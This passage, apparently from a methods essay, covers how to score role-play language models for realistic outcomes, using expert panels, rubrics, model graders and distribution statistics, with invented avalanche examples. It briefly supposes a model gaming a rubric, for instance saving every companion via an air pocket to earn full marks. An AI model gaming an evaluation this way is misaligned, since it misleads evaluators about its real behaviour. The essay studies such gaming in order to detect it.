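A 63-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with weakness on her left side. A student who is considering a brain abscess learns that she had dental work a month ago, and has to say what this does to the hypothesis. The answers run from −2 (ruled out, or almost) through 0 (no change) to +2 (certain, or almost). This is an item from a *script concordance test*, which has no officially correct answers. A panel of experienced clinicians takes the test first, and students then earn credit according to how many of the panel gave the same answer:

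credit = experts who chose this answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, show the calculation for a panel of ten who split 1, 2 and 7:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 7/7 = 1 |

This scoring method is attractive because the experts don't have to agree. A student who agrees with two of the ten still earns some credit, which seems fair when experienced doctors read the same case differently.

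Scores on these tests rise with training. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, reanalysed three of them. On the radiation oncology test, students on hospital placements averaged 51.6 points out of 100 and residents averaged 71.2. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT) in clinical neurology* reports good internal consistency for a test with 15 experts, who scored significantly higher than the students. But the test's developers had dropped every question on which the experts' answers didn't cluster around the most common one. That probably improves the statistics, but it also removes the most uncertain questions, which the format was designed for.

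Experts also score higher if their own answers are part of the key. *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test* (Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 14 experts on a closely related test of professional judgement. They averaged 81.9% when their own answers counted towards the key and 76.2% when they didn't.

The choice of panel has a fairly small effect on scores. *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 students against three panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 with residents as the panel, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones.

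### Gaming and other criticisms

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, concluded that this way of scoring "cannot be recommended". They found that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel, or if the same people answered again. They also found that extreme answers carry less expected credit than those near the middle. In one set of results they reanalysed, a person who answered 0 to every question without reading any would have beaten most of the real examinees.

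That set of results came from a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the exercise on their three tests, each of which had at least 15 experts:

| Test | Average examinee | Always answering 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With the larger panels, always answering 0 no longer beats the average examinee, but it still beats the average placement student in radiation oncology and is far better than guessing. Lubarsky and colleagues could lower the strategy's score in that test to more than two standard deviations below the average by removing most of the questions where 0 was the experts' most common answer, until such questions made up less than 7% of the test. In *The script concordance test*, Custers (2018) doubts that this would work for long, because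 students would learn to avoid 0 instead.

The key can also be illogical. Deschênes and colleagues give the example of a panel in which seven of ten experts say that new information makes a hypothesis "extremely weakened", while "weakened", "unchanged" and "strengthened" get one vote each. A student who answers "strengthened" earns the same 0.14 as one who answers "weakened", although "weakened" is much closer to the majority's answer.

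Custers's more basic objection is that the key treats the most popular opinion as the truth. The experts never have to explain their answers, so a student who agrees with the minority loses credit without finding out why. He would use the test for practice and competitions but not for exams that students can fail. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores measure agreement with pooled expert opinion rather than with an outside standard.

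*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes 750 such questions from ten international datasets. The model answers them as a student would, rather than writing what happens to a patient.

### The same formula on the avalanche

Applied to the invented avalanche panel's pooled distribution, the formula gives these credits:

| Result | Pooled share | Credit |
|---|---|---|
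| A: unharmed | 5% | 5/75 = 0.07 |
| B: full recovery | 10% | 10/75 = 0.13 |
| C: lasting injury | 10% | 10/75 = 0.13 |
| D: death | 75% | 75/75 = 1.00 |

A model that kills the companion in every playthrough scores 1.00. One that reproduces the experts' frequencies exactly averages

0.05 × 0.07 + 0.10 × 0.13 + 0.10 × 0.13 + 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.78

Partial credit therefore rewards the most common outcome rather than realism. It is barely better than an answer key that accepts only death, which would give the realistic model 0.75.

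The formula doesn't favour lenient models here, because the most common result is also the worst. It does favour them, as a single answer key did, in the case of the man who takes an antacid and goes to bed. With the same invented figure of 30 deaths in 100, a death scores 30/70, or 0.43, and survival scores 1. A realistic model therefore averages 0.83, while a model in which nobody ever dies averages 1.00.

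Medical schools ask each expert for one answer, but doing the same here would make the scoring key worse. All three avalanche experts consider death the most likely result, so death would score 1 and every other outcome 0. The key would then leave out the 45 survivors the invented rescue doctor expects.

Assigning different fixed credits to the endings wouldn't solve the problem, because a model would still get the highest average by always writing the ending that earns the most. A realistic model can tie for first place only if every ending earns the same credit, and then the credit doesn't depend on the ending. A rubric for one playthrough should therefore give no credit for the ending. To judge how often each ending occurs, the evaluator should compare many playthroughs with the distribution.

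### From written reasons to criteria

A rubric can score how the story reaches its ending. The experts have already described much of this in the reasons they wrote next to their figures, although someone should check that the reasons match the figures before using them in a rubric.

In *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026) checked whether experts' answers were consistent with their reasons. They call this "calibration", but it doesn't involve comparing probabilities with events. Sixteen physiotherapists answered 21 script concordance questions and briefly justified each answer. Of the 336 answers, 37 seemed inconsistent with the reasons given. The inconsistency was beyond doubt in 6 cases and fairly clear in 11, while in the other 20 the reason was too incomplete to be sure. A statistical model used to detect unexpected answers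 flagged only 11 answers, including 3 of the 37 but none of the 6 certain cases.

The statistics also flagged 11 answers, four of them from one expert whose reasons did match the answers. Two researchers independently reviewed that expert's answers to five questions and agreed that all five were wrong. Perdrix and colleagues recommend using both methods, which seems right even though the study is small. None of their methods made the panel more uniform. In an elicitation, an equivalent mismatch between answer and reasons would be a doctor who puts 11 of 20 chips on death but writes that most companions are still breathing when the patrol arrives. The facilitator should ask which of the two the doctor meant.

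The rubric takes its time course from the travel times in the invented rescue doctor's reasons, which mean the patrol can't arrive in less than 20 minutes. It takes a causal step from the doctor's remark that few people survive that long without an air pocket, so the story should include what happened to the companion under the snow. If the companion survives, the story should include an air pocket or some other cause.

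The facilitator can get the remaining criteria with two more questions. "What would you notice on the way to each result?" brings out warning signs, such as whether the companion is breathing when the rescuers clear the snow from the face, or whether the man's chest pain comes back during the night. "What would make you stop believing the story?" brings out results outside every expert's range. The doctor allows for all four avalanche results, so none of them qualifies on its own, but a combination can, such as a full recovery after a long time without a heartbeat.

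Criteria shouldn't require anyone in the story to know the future. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 17,688 criteria written from the records of 405 patients, each based on the evidence available when the decision was due. By the same rule, an avalanche rubric shouldn't require the skier to tell the patrol how deep the companion is buried.

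Zhang and colleagues also recorded errors separately from omissions. Errors were the main problem when models had to determine the stage of a cancer (48.2%), while omissions were more common in the initial examinations (33.4%). The distinction is useful for role-play too. A story should lose points if it has a patrol arrive after three minutes, which is a mistake, but a story that never mentions the time may just be short, so it should earn no points for timing rather than lose any.

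### A sample rubric

The following rubric for the avalanche scenario uses the invented experts' reasons, and its points are also invented:

| Criterion | What it checks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 minutes pass between the burial and the patrol's arrival. | Time course | +3 |
| The story says how the rescuers search, for example with a transceiver or a probe. | Causal step | +2 |
| The story says whether the companion is breathing or conscious when the rescuers reach them, or that nobody finds them. | Warning sign | +2 |
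| The final result has a stated cause, such as lack of air, cold, an injury or an air pocket. | Causal step | +3 |
| The companion survives, and the story gives no reason. | Unexplained rescue | −4 |
| Somebody else digs the companion out before the patrol arrives, though nothing earlier suggested that anyone was nearby. | Unexplained rescue | −4 |
| The story contradicts another fixed fact, for example by giving the skier a phone signal. | Consistency | −5 |
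| Rescuers find the companion without a heartbeat after 20 to 60 minutes, and the companion recovers fully. | Outside every expert's range | −5 |

The score is the total divided by 10, the most a playthrough can earn. Three invented playthroughs show how it works:

- The patrol arrives after 25 minutes and finds the companion with a transceiver. The companion is conscious, having had an air pocket in front of the face, and goes home that evening with a sore wrist. This earns 10 out of 10 although result A is rare.
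- The skier fetches help, but the companion dies. The story says nothing else. This earns 0, although death is the commonest result.
- The patrol is back "in no time" and finds the companion with a transceiver, awake and laughing. The story doesn't explain why. This earns 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

The second and third playthroughs have the same score, but only the third looks like softening, so the evaluator should report how often each deduction applies as well as the average score.

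Before using the rubric, the evaluator can ask the experts to write one believable playthrough for each result from A to D. All four should earn full marks. If the story in which the companion dies scores 10 and the one with a lasting injury scores 7, some criterion is giving points for the ending itself, and the evaluator should rewrite that criterion.

A model can easily satisfy even a good rubric without producing realistic consequences. It could save the companion with an air pocket in all 100 playthroughs and earn full marks each time, and only a count of the endings would reveal the problem. The evaluator should also keep the criteria out of the model's instructions. When Zhang and colleagues gave models more detailed, checklist-like requests, the models made better decisions but also made more claims that the patient's record didn't support. A role-play model that sees the rubric will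 probably mention air pockets because they are on the list.

### What physicians contributed to HealthBench

Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, describes 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria, and more than 48,000 criteria in total. In the guide's example, a 45-year-old woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. An answer earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear, but loses 8 for inventing clinical information. The score is the sum of the points divided by the most an answer could earn. A single answer's score can be negative, but the lowest possible overall average is zero.

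The physicians helped validate the test in two ways. They strongly agreed on criteria for 34 important behaviours, and a stricter version of the test, covering 3,671 of the conversations, uses only those criteria. They also judged whether sample answers met particular criteria, and comparing a model grader's verdicts with their majority verdict shows whether the grader can be trusted. A role-play test could copy both steps by having a second group of experts say which criteria they would keep and then score some playthroughs by hand.

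However, the marks are hard to interpret without knowing how experts would score. Physicians who wrote HealthBench answers without help from AI scored only 13%. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. A busy doctor writes what the patient needs, but a long list of criteria presumably favours whoever writes the most. A role-play rubric with 30 criteria could likewise favour long-winded stories, which is a reason to stop at about eight criteria.

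Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average as a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores nothing, and one that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least 10, scores

(*s* − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 12 criteria scores 14%, whereas a plain average would give it 40%. This is meant to stop answers from earning credit for scattered details while leaving out important steps. A threshold on the count doesn't guarantee that, since ten minor criteria are enough to reach it. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious a mistake is. For role-play, it would be simpler to fail any playthrough that contradicts a fixed fact or describes something impossible, whatever else it gets right.

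### Language models as graders

A test with 30 scenarios, 100 playthroughs of each and eight criteria requires 24,000 grading decisions. Few evaluators can pay experts to make them all, so a language model usually does most of the grading. The public version of HealthBench gives the model the whole conversation and one criterion at a time to check whether the answer meets it.

Model graders can come close to human graders on simple yes-or-no questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model grader judged whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. The model agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model and two of the researchers agreed on whether an answer met a criterion in 89.3% of 664 cases, but agreed on which step of the answer the criterion referred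 to only 80.7% of the time. A criterion such as "the lack of air leads to the death" may be similarly hard to grade because the grader must connect two parts of the story. Splitting it into "the companion runs out of air" and "the story gives this as the cause of death" should help.

Model graders agree less with people when the criteria are more subjective and people themselves disagree more. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model graders with three people who rated the same answers by several rubrics. For the quality of the work, the correlation between graders and people was 0.42, nearly as high as the 0.47 among the people. For two more subjective rubrics, it fell to 0.21 and 0.24, while the correlation among the people fell only to about 0.36.

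Human disagreement also limits how well any grader can do. Given how often Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians disagreed, even a perfect grader could match an individual physician in only about 89% of cases.

A model grader can also fail on cases that people find clear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when a user contradicts them. When two human annotators agreed on a label, the model grader usually matched them, in 84 to 96% of cases. But it matched them in only 44.9% of cases on a label with four options for what became of the chatbot's original claim. That figure rose to 85.2% when the four options were merged into two (the chatbot kept its claim or dropped it). The paper suggests that the four-way distinction is hard for everyone, because humans often disagreed about it too, but that can't fully explain the 44.9%,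 which covers only cases where the humans agreed.

Graders often disagree about middle scores. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which scored answers from 0 to 3, a person's scores and a model's scores differed mainly in whether an answer got a 1 or a 2. Yes-or-no criteria avoid this problem if they don't require the grader to judge a matter of degree. For example, "the rescue takes at least 20 minutes" is better than "the rescue takes a realistic amount of time."

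An agreement rate can also hide a grader that is consistently too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model graders with experts on 100 samples. The graders agreed with the experts 89 to 98% of the time when the experts said a criterion wasn't met, but only 22 to 49% of the time when the experts said it was. A grader like this could miss a brief mention of an air pocket, deduct four points for an unexplained survival and make a fair story look like a softened one. The evaluator should therefore measure agreement separately for criteria the experts consider met and unmet.

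Model graders that agree with one another may still disagree with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested clarifying the parts of a rubric on which model graders disagreed. For a set of text summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another but no more with the experts, and for HealthBench the targeted edits had no detectable benefit. Taking a majority vote may not help either. In the study of AI co-scientists, a majority vote of three graders matched the experts' overall preference 69.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the best single grader.

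In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of thousands of turns in scripted conversations. Single model graders were unreliable, but a combination of them correlated about 30% better with the human ratings. Unlike a majority vote, the combination had learned from human ratings how to use each grader's scores, so an evaluator who wants this benefit still has to pay people to score some playthroughs.

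### Checking the labels from A to D

The grader also places each playthrough's ending on the outcome scale. These labels earn no points in the rubric, but the evaluator needs them to count how often each outcome occurs. Mistakes in these labels are more dangerous than mistakes in the rubric, because a grader that labels injuries as recoveries will make a realistic model look lenient.

Exact agreement may be modest on an ordered scale even when the grader is good. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a model grader with the combined labels of five experts on a five-level score. The grader matched the combined label exactly on 66.7% of items and was within one level on 98.5%. Agreement was 0.84 on a measure that penalizes large errors more than small ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 on the same measure.

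When measuring softening, though, an error of one level can matter. If a third of the labels are one level off, the errors partly cancel out when they go both ways equally, but if they are all too mild, the scores will show softening that isn't in the stories.

To check the grader's labels, the evaluator needs people to label some playthroughs too. A random sample from a realistic model would be mostly deaths, so it is better to choose about equal numbers of each outcome and write extra stories where there are too few. Two people label the playthroughs independently, without seeing the grader's labels, and then settle their differences. They don't need to be rescue doctors, since anyone who has read the scale's rules can tell that a limp after six months is a lasting injury. Stories that stop too early and refusals to continue need a separate label because they have no outcome.

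The evaluator then counts how the grader labelled the playthroughs that people assigned to each result. In this invented check, there are 50 of each:

| People's label | Grader: A | Grader: B | Grader: C | Grader: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unharmed | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: full recovery | 8 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| C: lasting injury | 0 | 12 | 37 | 1 |
| D: death | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 |

The grader is right in 174 of 200 cases (87%) and is never off by more than one level. But 22 of its 26 errors make the result too mild, and it scores nearly a quarter of lasting injuries as full recoveries.

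How much this matters depends on the scenario. If a model's avalanche stories match the invented experts' pooled distribution of 5, 10, 10 and 75, the grader will on average report about 6, 11, 11 and 72, which is close enough. But in another invented scenario, where most outcomes are injuries and the true distribution is 10, 30, 50 and 10, the grader will report about 14, 37, 38 and 11. The reported share of lasting injuries is about a quarter too low, so the model will look too lenient even though its stories are exactly right.

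The evaluator could correct the counts using these error rates, but the rates are uncertain. The grader calls 24% of lasting injuries recoveries, and with 50 playthroughs that figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It is better to read the 12 misgraded stories first. If the limp usually appears in the last sentence, after a cheerful scene in the hospital, telling the grader to start from the companion's condition at six months may fix most of the errors. The evaluator then has to repeat the check on new playthroughs, because the old ones influenced the instructions.

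Another easy way to test the grader is to edit the stories. If the evaluator changes only "still limps" to "walks normally", the label should change from C to B. It should stay the same if the evaluator only makes the doctors friendlier and the weather sunnier.

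## Comparing many playthroughs with the experts' distribution

Once the endings have their labels from A to D, the evaluator can count them. Here are 40 invented playthroughs of the avalanche scenario, next to the invented experts' pooled distribution:

| Result after six months | Playthroughs | Share | Experts' pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unharmed | 14 | 35% | 5% |
| B: full recovery | 12 | 30% | 10% |
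| C: lasting injury | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| D: death | 10 | 25% | 75% |

This model is obviously too mild. Most cases will be less obvious, so the evaluator will need to measure the gap between the two columns and estimate how much of it could be due to chance.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the difference in mean severity. If A counts as 0, B as 1, C as 2 and D as 3, the experts' mean is 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.55. The 40 playthroughs total 50 points, for a mean of 1.25, so the model's endings are 1.3 steps milder on average. This measure shows whether the endings are too mild or too severe overall, but opposite errors cancel out. For example, a model that never writes an injury, and instead leaves 15 of 100 companions unharmed and has 85 die, also averages 2.55.

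The *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein distance, catches that model. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move how many steps to turn one into the other. On an ordered scale, it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares, as in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which uses it for answers on a five-point scale. For the avalanche:

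| | Experts | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| A or B | 15% | 65% | 50 points |
| A, B or C | 25% | 75% | 50 points |

The gaps add up to 130 points, or 1.3 steps. This equals the difference in means because all three gaps go the same way. To compare scales of different lengths, evaluators can divide by the longest possible distance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by 9 for answers from 1 to 10. The longest possible distance on the avalanche scale is 3, so dividing 1.3 by 3 gives 0.43.

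Some other common measures ignore the order of the results. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes one of them, the *total variation distance*, as the smallest share of cases that would have to change category for the distributions to match. Here it is 50%. It would be 15% for a model that turned 15 of the 75 deaths into lasting injuries and also for one that turned them into bruises, whereas the earth mover's distance would be 0.15 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

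The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* also uses, has a different problem in small samples. In the direction that paper uses, it becomes infinite if the model never produces a result that the experts consider possible. An unharmed companion is rare enough that even a perfectly realistic model has about a 13% chance of never producing one in 40 playthroughs.

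*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) warns about a "Turing test" that compares a random answer from the model with a random human one and checks which is more typical of humans. A model that always gives the most common human answer can't lose this comparison. In the avalanche scenario, such a model would kill everyone every time, so the test has the same flaw as partial credit for endings.

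### Testing for luck

A goodness-of-fit test shows how surprising the counts would be if the model really followed the experts' distribution. The usual version adds up

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

over the results. According to Penn State's *Lesson 16*, a rule of thumb for the two-category version is that both expected counts should be at least 5. With 40 playthroughs, the experts' pool predicts only 2, 4 and 4 for the three kinds of survival, so it is safer to merge them. The prediction is then 10 survivors and 30 deaths, the model has 30 survivors and 10 deaths, and the sum is 400/10 + 400/30 = 53.3. A realistic model would reach that by luck less than once in a billion tests.

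The test result doesn't show how large the gap is, since a big enough sample makes any gap significant. If the experts' figure is 75% deaths, a model that produces 73% fails the test over 3,000 playthroughs, although no avalanche expert could tell the two rates apart. The test also treats the experts' figure as exact, when it is an estimate.

The share of severe outcomes is easier to explain to people who haven't studied statistics. In the invented playthroughs, 25% of companions die. The Wilson interval, which NIST, the US standards institute, includes in its statistics handbook, shows how precise that figure is. For a share *p* in *n* playthroughs, its 95% limits are

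[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives 14% to 40%. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would work almost as well here, but it fails for the most lenient models. If nobody died in 40 playthroughs, the textbook formula would put the death rate at exactly 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 9%.

Counting only deaths misses any softening among the survivors.

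### Softening or exaggeration?

A distance can't show whether a model is too mild or too harsh, because it is positive either way. All the models in this table are invented:

| Model | A | B | C | D | Difference in mean | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 playthroughs | 35% | 30% | 10% | 25% | −1.30 | 1.30 |
| Somewhat mild | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Everyone dies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +0.45 | 0.45 |
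| No injuries | 15% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Survivors unharmed | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | −0.30 | 0.30 |

The second and third models are equally far from the experts' distribution, but one is too lenient and the other kills every companion. The goodness-of-fit test doesn't show the direction of the error either, because it squares the differences. With 30 deaths expected in 40 playthroughs, its statistic is 3.3 for both 25 deaths and 35.

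An evaluator should therefore report the distance together with the difference in means. If the two are the same size, all the errors go in one direction. If the distance is larger, as with the model that writes no injuries, the errors go in both directions, and the evaluator should say so instead of calling the model soft or harsh.

Scoring the results from 0 to 3 also treats the steps as equal, although most people would consider going from a lasting injury to death worse than going from unharmed to a week in hospital. Scoring them 0, 1, 4 and 10 instead gives the experts a mean of 8.0 and the 40 playthroughs a mean of 3.2. The model is still too mild, and it would be with any scores that keep the results in the same order, because at every cutoff on the scale it puts a larger share of companions on the mild side than the experts do.

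The model without injuries looks exactly right with equal steps but too harsh with 0, 1, 4 and 10 (8.5 against the experts' 8.0). Someone who considers any hospital stay nearly as bad as death might use 0, 2, 2.5 and 3, which makes the model look too mild (2.55 against 2.70). Avalanche experts have no special authority over these numbers. The evaluator should choose them in advance, publish them, and report any verdict that changes under other reasonable choices.

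### Whether the finding survives the experts' disagreement

The Wilson interval for the death rate in the 40 playthroughs has an upper limit of 40%. The lowest death rate given by any of the three experts is the invented doctor's 55%, so the model is too mild even by that estimate.

The doctor was also unsure, and considered death rates from 37% to 73% plausible, a range that overlaps with the model's interval. The evaluator can account for this by letting the true rate vary as the doctor's Dirichlet distribution allows. A realistic model would then write 10 or fewer deaths in 40 playthroughs about 1.5% of the time. That is weaker evidence than one in a billion, but still fairly strong, and it comes from the expert most favourable to the model.

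The model's distance from the experts can be judged against the experts' distances from one another. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) uses a similar baseline for models' everyday likelihood judgements, the distance between a held-out group of people and the other participants. In the avalanche example, the two invented experts furthest apart are the patroller and the doctor, at 0.75. The model is 0.85 from the doctor, its nearest expert, and 1.60 from the patroller, so it is further from every expert than any two experts are from each other, though only slightly in the doctor's case.

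A realistic model wouldn't score exactly zero either. In 40 playthroughs, luck alone would put it about 0.13 from the pool on average.

### How many playthroughs

Forty playthroughs were enough because the invented model was so lenient. For subtler softening, NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives this formula:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the experts' death rate and *p*₁ is the model's death rate that the evaluator wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a realistic model, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a model with a death rate of *p*₁ four times out of five. Against the experts' 75%, the formula gives:

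| Model's true death rate | Playthroughs needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 18 |
| 60% | 71 |
| 65% | 157 |
| 70% | 610 |

Correcting for the fact that deaths come in whole numbers raises the 71 to 78. With only 40 playthroughs, an evaluator would have about a 44% chance of missing a model with 60% deaths.

The last row is rarely worth the money, because more playthroughs measure the model more precisely but don't make the experts more certain. If the experts' estimates of how often the character dies range from 55% to 90%, they give no grounds for faulting a model that writes a death in 70% of playthroughs.

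The formula also assumes that each playthrough is a fresh draw, but language models often repeat themselves. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer survey questions as various invented people. When the same invented person was asked the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases. Forty playthroughs of one text may therefore contain much less information than they seem to.

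One solution is to write several versions of the scenario that give the same facts in different words. In open-ended survey tasks on four small models, Jang and colleagues found that rephrasing the question made the answers much more varied, while changing only the spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Varying the wording is also closer to real use, since players word things differently.

Playthroughs of the same version may still resemble one another, so the interval should account for that. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* handles the equivalent problem in surveys by putting an adjusted sample size into the Wilson formula. If the 40 invented playthroughs came from ten versions with four playthroughs each, and the correlation between two endings of the same version is 0.5, they count as about 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 16 independent playthroughs.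 The interval for deaths then widens to between 10% and 49%, which is still slightly below the doctor's 55%.

The evaluator should keep the settings that real players get, including the temperature, which controls randomness, and start every playthrough in a new conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test when they drew random numbers in separate calls, but models did better when they wrote many numbers in one response. A model that writes 40 avalanche stories in a row could likewise vary the endings because it can see the earlier ones, so the evaluator would learn nothing about the single story each player gets.

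### Why one scenario isn't enough

Ten thousand playthroughs of the avalanche scenario would show very precisely how one model handles one buried skier, but the model may handle heart attacks or job offers quite differently.

*BehaviorBench* shows how much such results can vary. Twenty models predicted people's choices in economic games from the same people's choices in other games, and the benchmark compared the predicted and real distributions. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest on the smallest acceptable offer when two people split $100, with an earth mover's distance of 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its distance was 36.3 on a choice between cooperating with a partner and betraying them. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, was one of the worst on the first game (28.4) and the best on the second (9.5). Testing only the second game would suggest that the small model predicts people's choices far better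 than GPT-5.6 Sol.

To see what this means for a test's budget, suppose an evaluator can afford 3,000 playthroughs and wants to know how far a model's death rates are from the experts' on average. Suppose also that the model's error varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that luck affects each scenario as much as it does the avalanche:

| Scenarios | Playthroughs of each | Standard error of the average |
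|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 20.0 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 75 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.4 |

Expert panels are expensive compared with playthroughs, so few evaluators could afford what the last row requires. The table still suggests spending money on another scenario before running the hundredth playthrough of an old one.

The scenarios should also differ in how they usually end, because a model may always write the most common ending. In the same study, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. A role-play model that did this would have every companion die in the avalanche scenario, where death is the usual result. But every man who took an antacid and went to bed would survive, if only 30 of 100 such men die (an invented figure). The model would look soft if tested only on antacid scenarios and harsh if tested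 only on avalanches, when its actual fault is a lack of variety. Softening should show up in both kinds of scenario, as it does in the 40 invented playthroughs, where death is rare even though it is the usual result.

Models' answers often vary less than real people's. *BehaviorBench* reports the spread of answers for six leading general-purpose models. Their averages were fairly close to the human averages, but their standard deviations were only 53% to 70% of the human figure. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93%, but its averages were no better than those of most of the others, and it was among the weakest at predicting individual answers. The tasks were games and personality questions, so these percentages don't apply to injuries. They do suggest that evaluators should check the spread of endings as well as the average.

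### The poor choice against a better one

So far, the player has always made the same mistake. A model could write realistic results for that mistake without paying any attention to it, for example if it has learned that avalanche stories usually end in death. The evaluator therefore has to run the better choice too, as when experts can give only an ordering, and keep everything else unchanged. Suppose the invented experts expect 75 of 100 companions to die if the skier leaves and 25 if the skier searches at once:

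| | Deaths after leaving | Deaths after searching | Difference | Deaths overall if half the players leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 50% |
| Model 1 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 25% |

Model 1 passes any test that uses only the poor choice, and Model 2 matches the experts' overall death rate exactly, but a player learns nothing about searching from either because the choice makes no difference. Model 3 may well be the best of the three for a training exercise. It is too mild after both choices, but a player who tries both will learn that leaving leads to more deaths.

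The difference between two death rates is harder to measure than a single rate because luck affects both. In the avalanche example, the evaluator needs twice as many playthroughs of each choice to get the same precision, so four times as many in total. Suppose the invented model with 10 deaths in 40 playthroughs after leaving has 8 in 40 after searching. The difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +23. The evaluator can't tell whether the choice affects the death rate in these stories, but can say that the difference is much smaller than the experts' 50 points.

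There is good evidence that realistic simulated answers don't guarantee realistic differences between conditions. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages meant to influence them on climate change or no message. Three small commercial models simulated each person from a profile. Li and Ji measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones and, separately, how far the simulated effect of each message was from its real effect.

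The correlation between the two errors across countries was only 0.10. The models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of two ordinary regression models (off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24), but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about twice as much as the regressions' estimates. The regressions had an advantage because they were trained on human answers to the same questions.

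Making the models' answers more realistic could even make the estimated effects of the messages less accurate. Li and Ji tested several sets of instructions by simulating people who had seen no message, and the models answered most realistically when shown examples from similar people. With these instructions, the error in the effects grew in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error in how much the messages changed people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. An evaluator or developer who tunes a role-play model until its avalanche deaths look right could likewise make the effects of choices less accurate without noticing.

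The study is limited as evidence about role-play because it covers climate messages, uses lightweight models, and mostly measures realism person by person instead of comparing distributions. If a model matches the experts' distribution of outcomes both after leaving and after searching, it must also match the difference between the two choices. Checking only one choice, or pooling the results of both, could miss an error in that difference.

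Models can also get the difference right and the distributions wrong, like Model 3. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave several older models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models reproduced most of the effects that the experiments had found in people, but the distributions of their decisions often differed from the human ones, partly in how spread out they were. A test for softening therefore needs both comparisons, and a model should have to do well on each.

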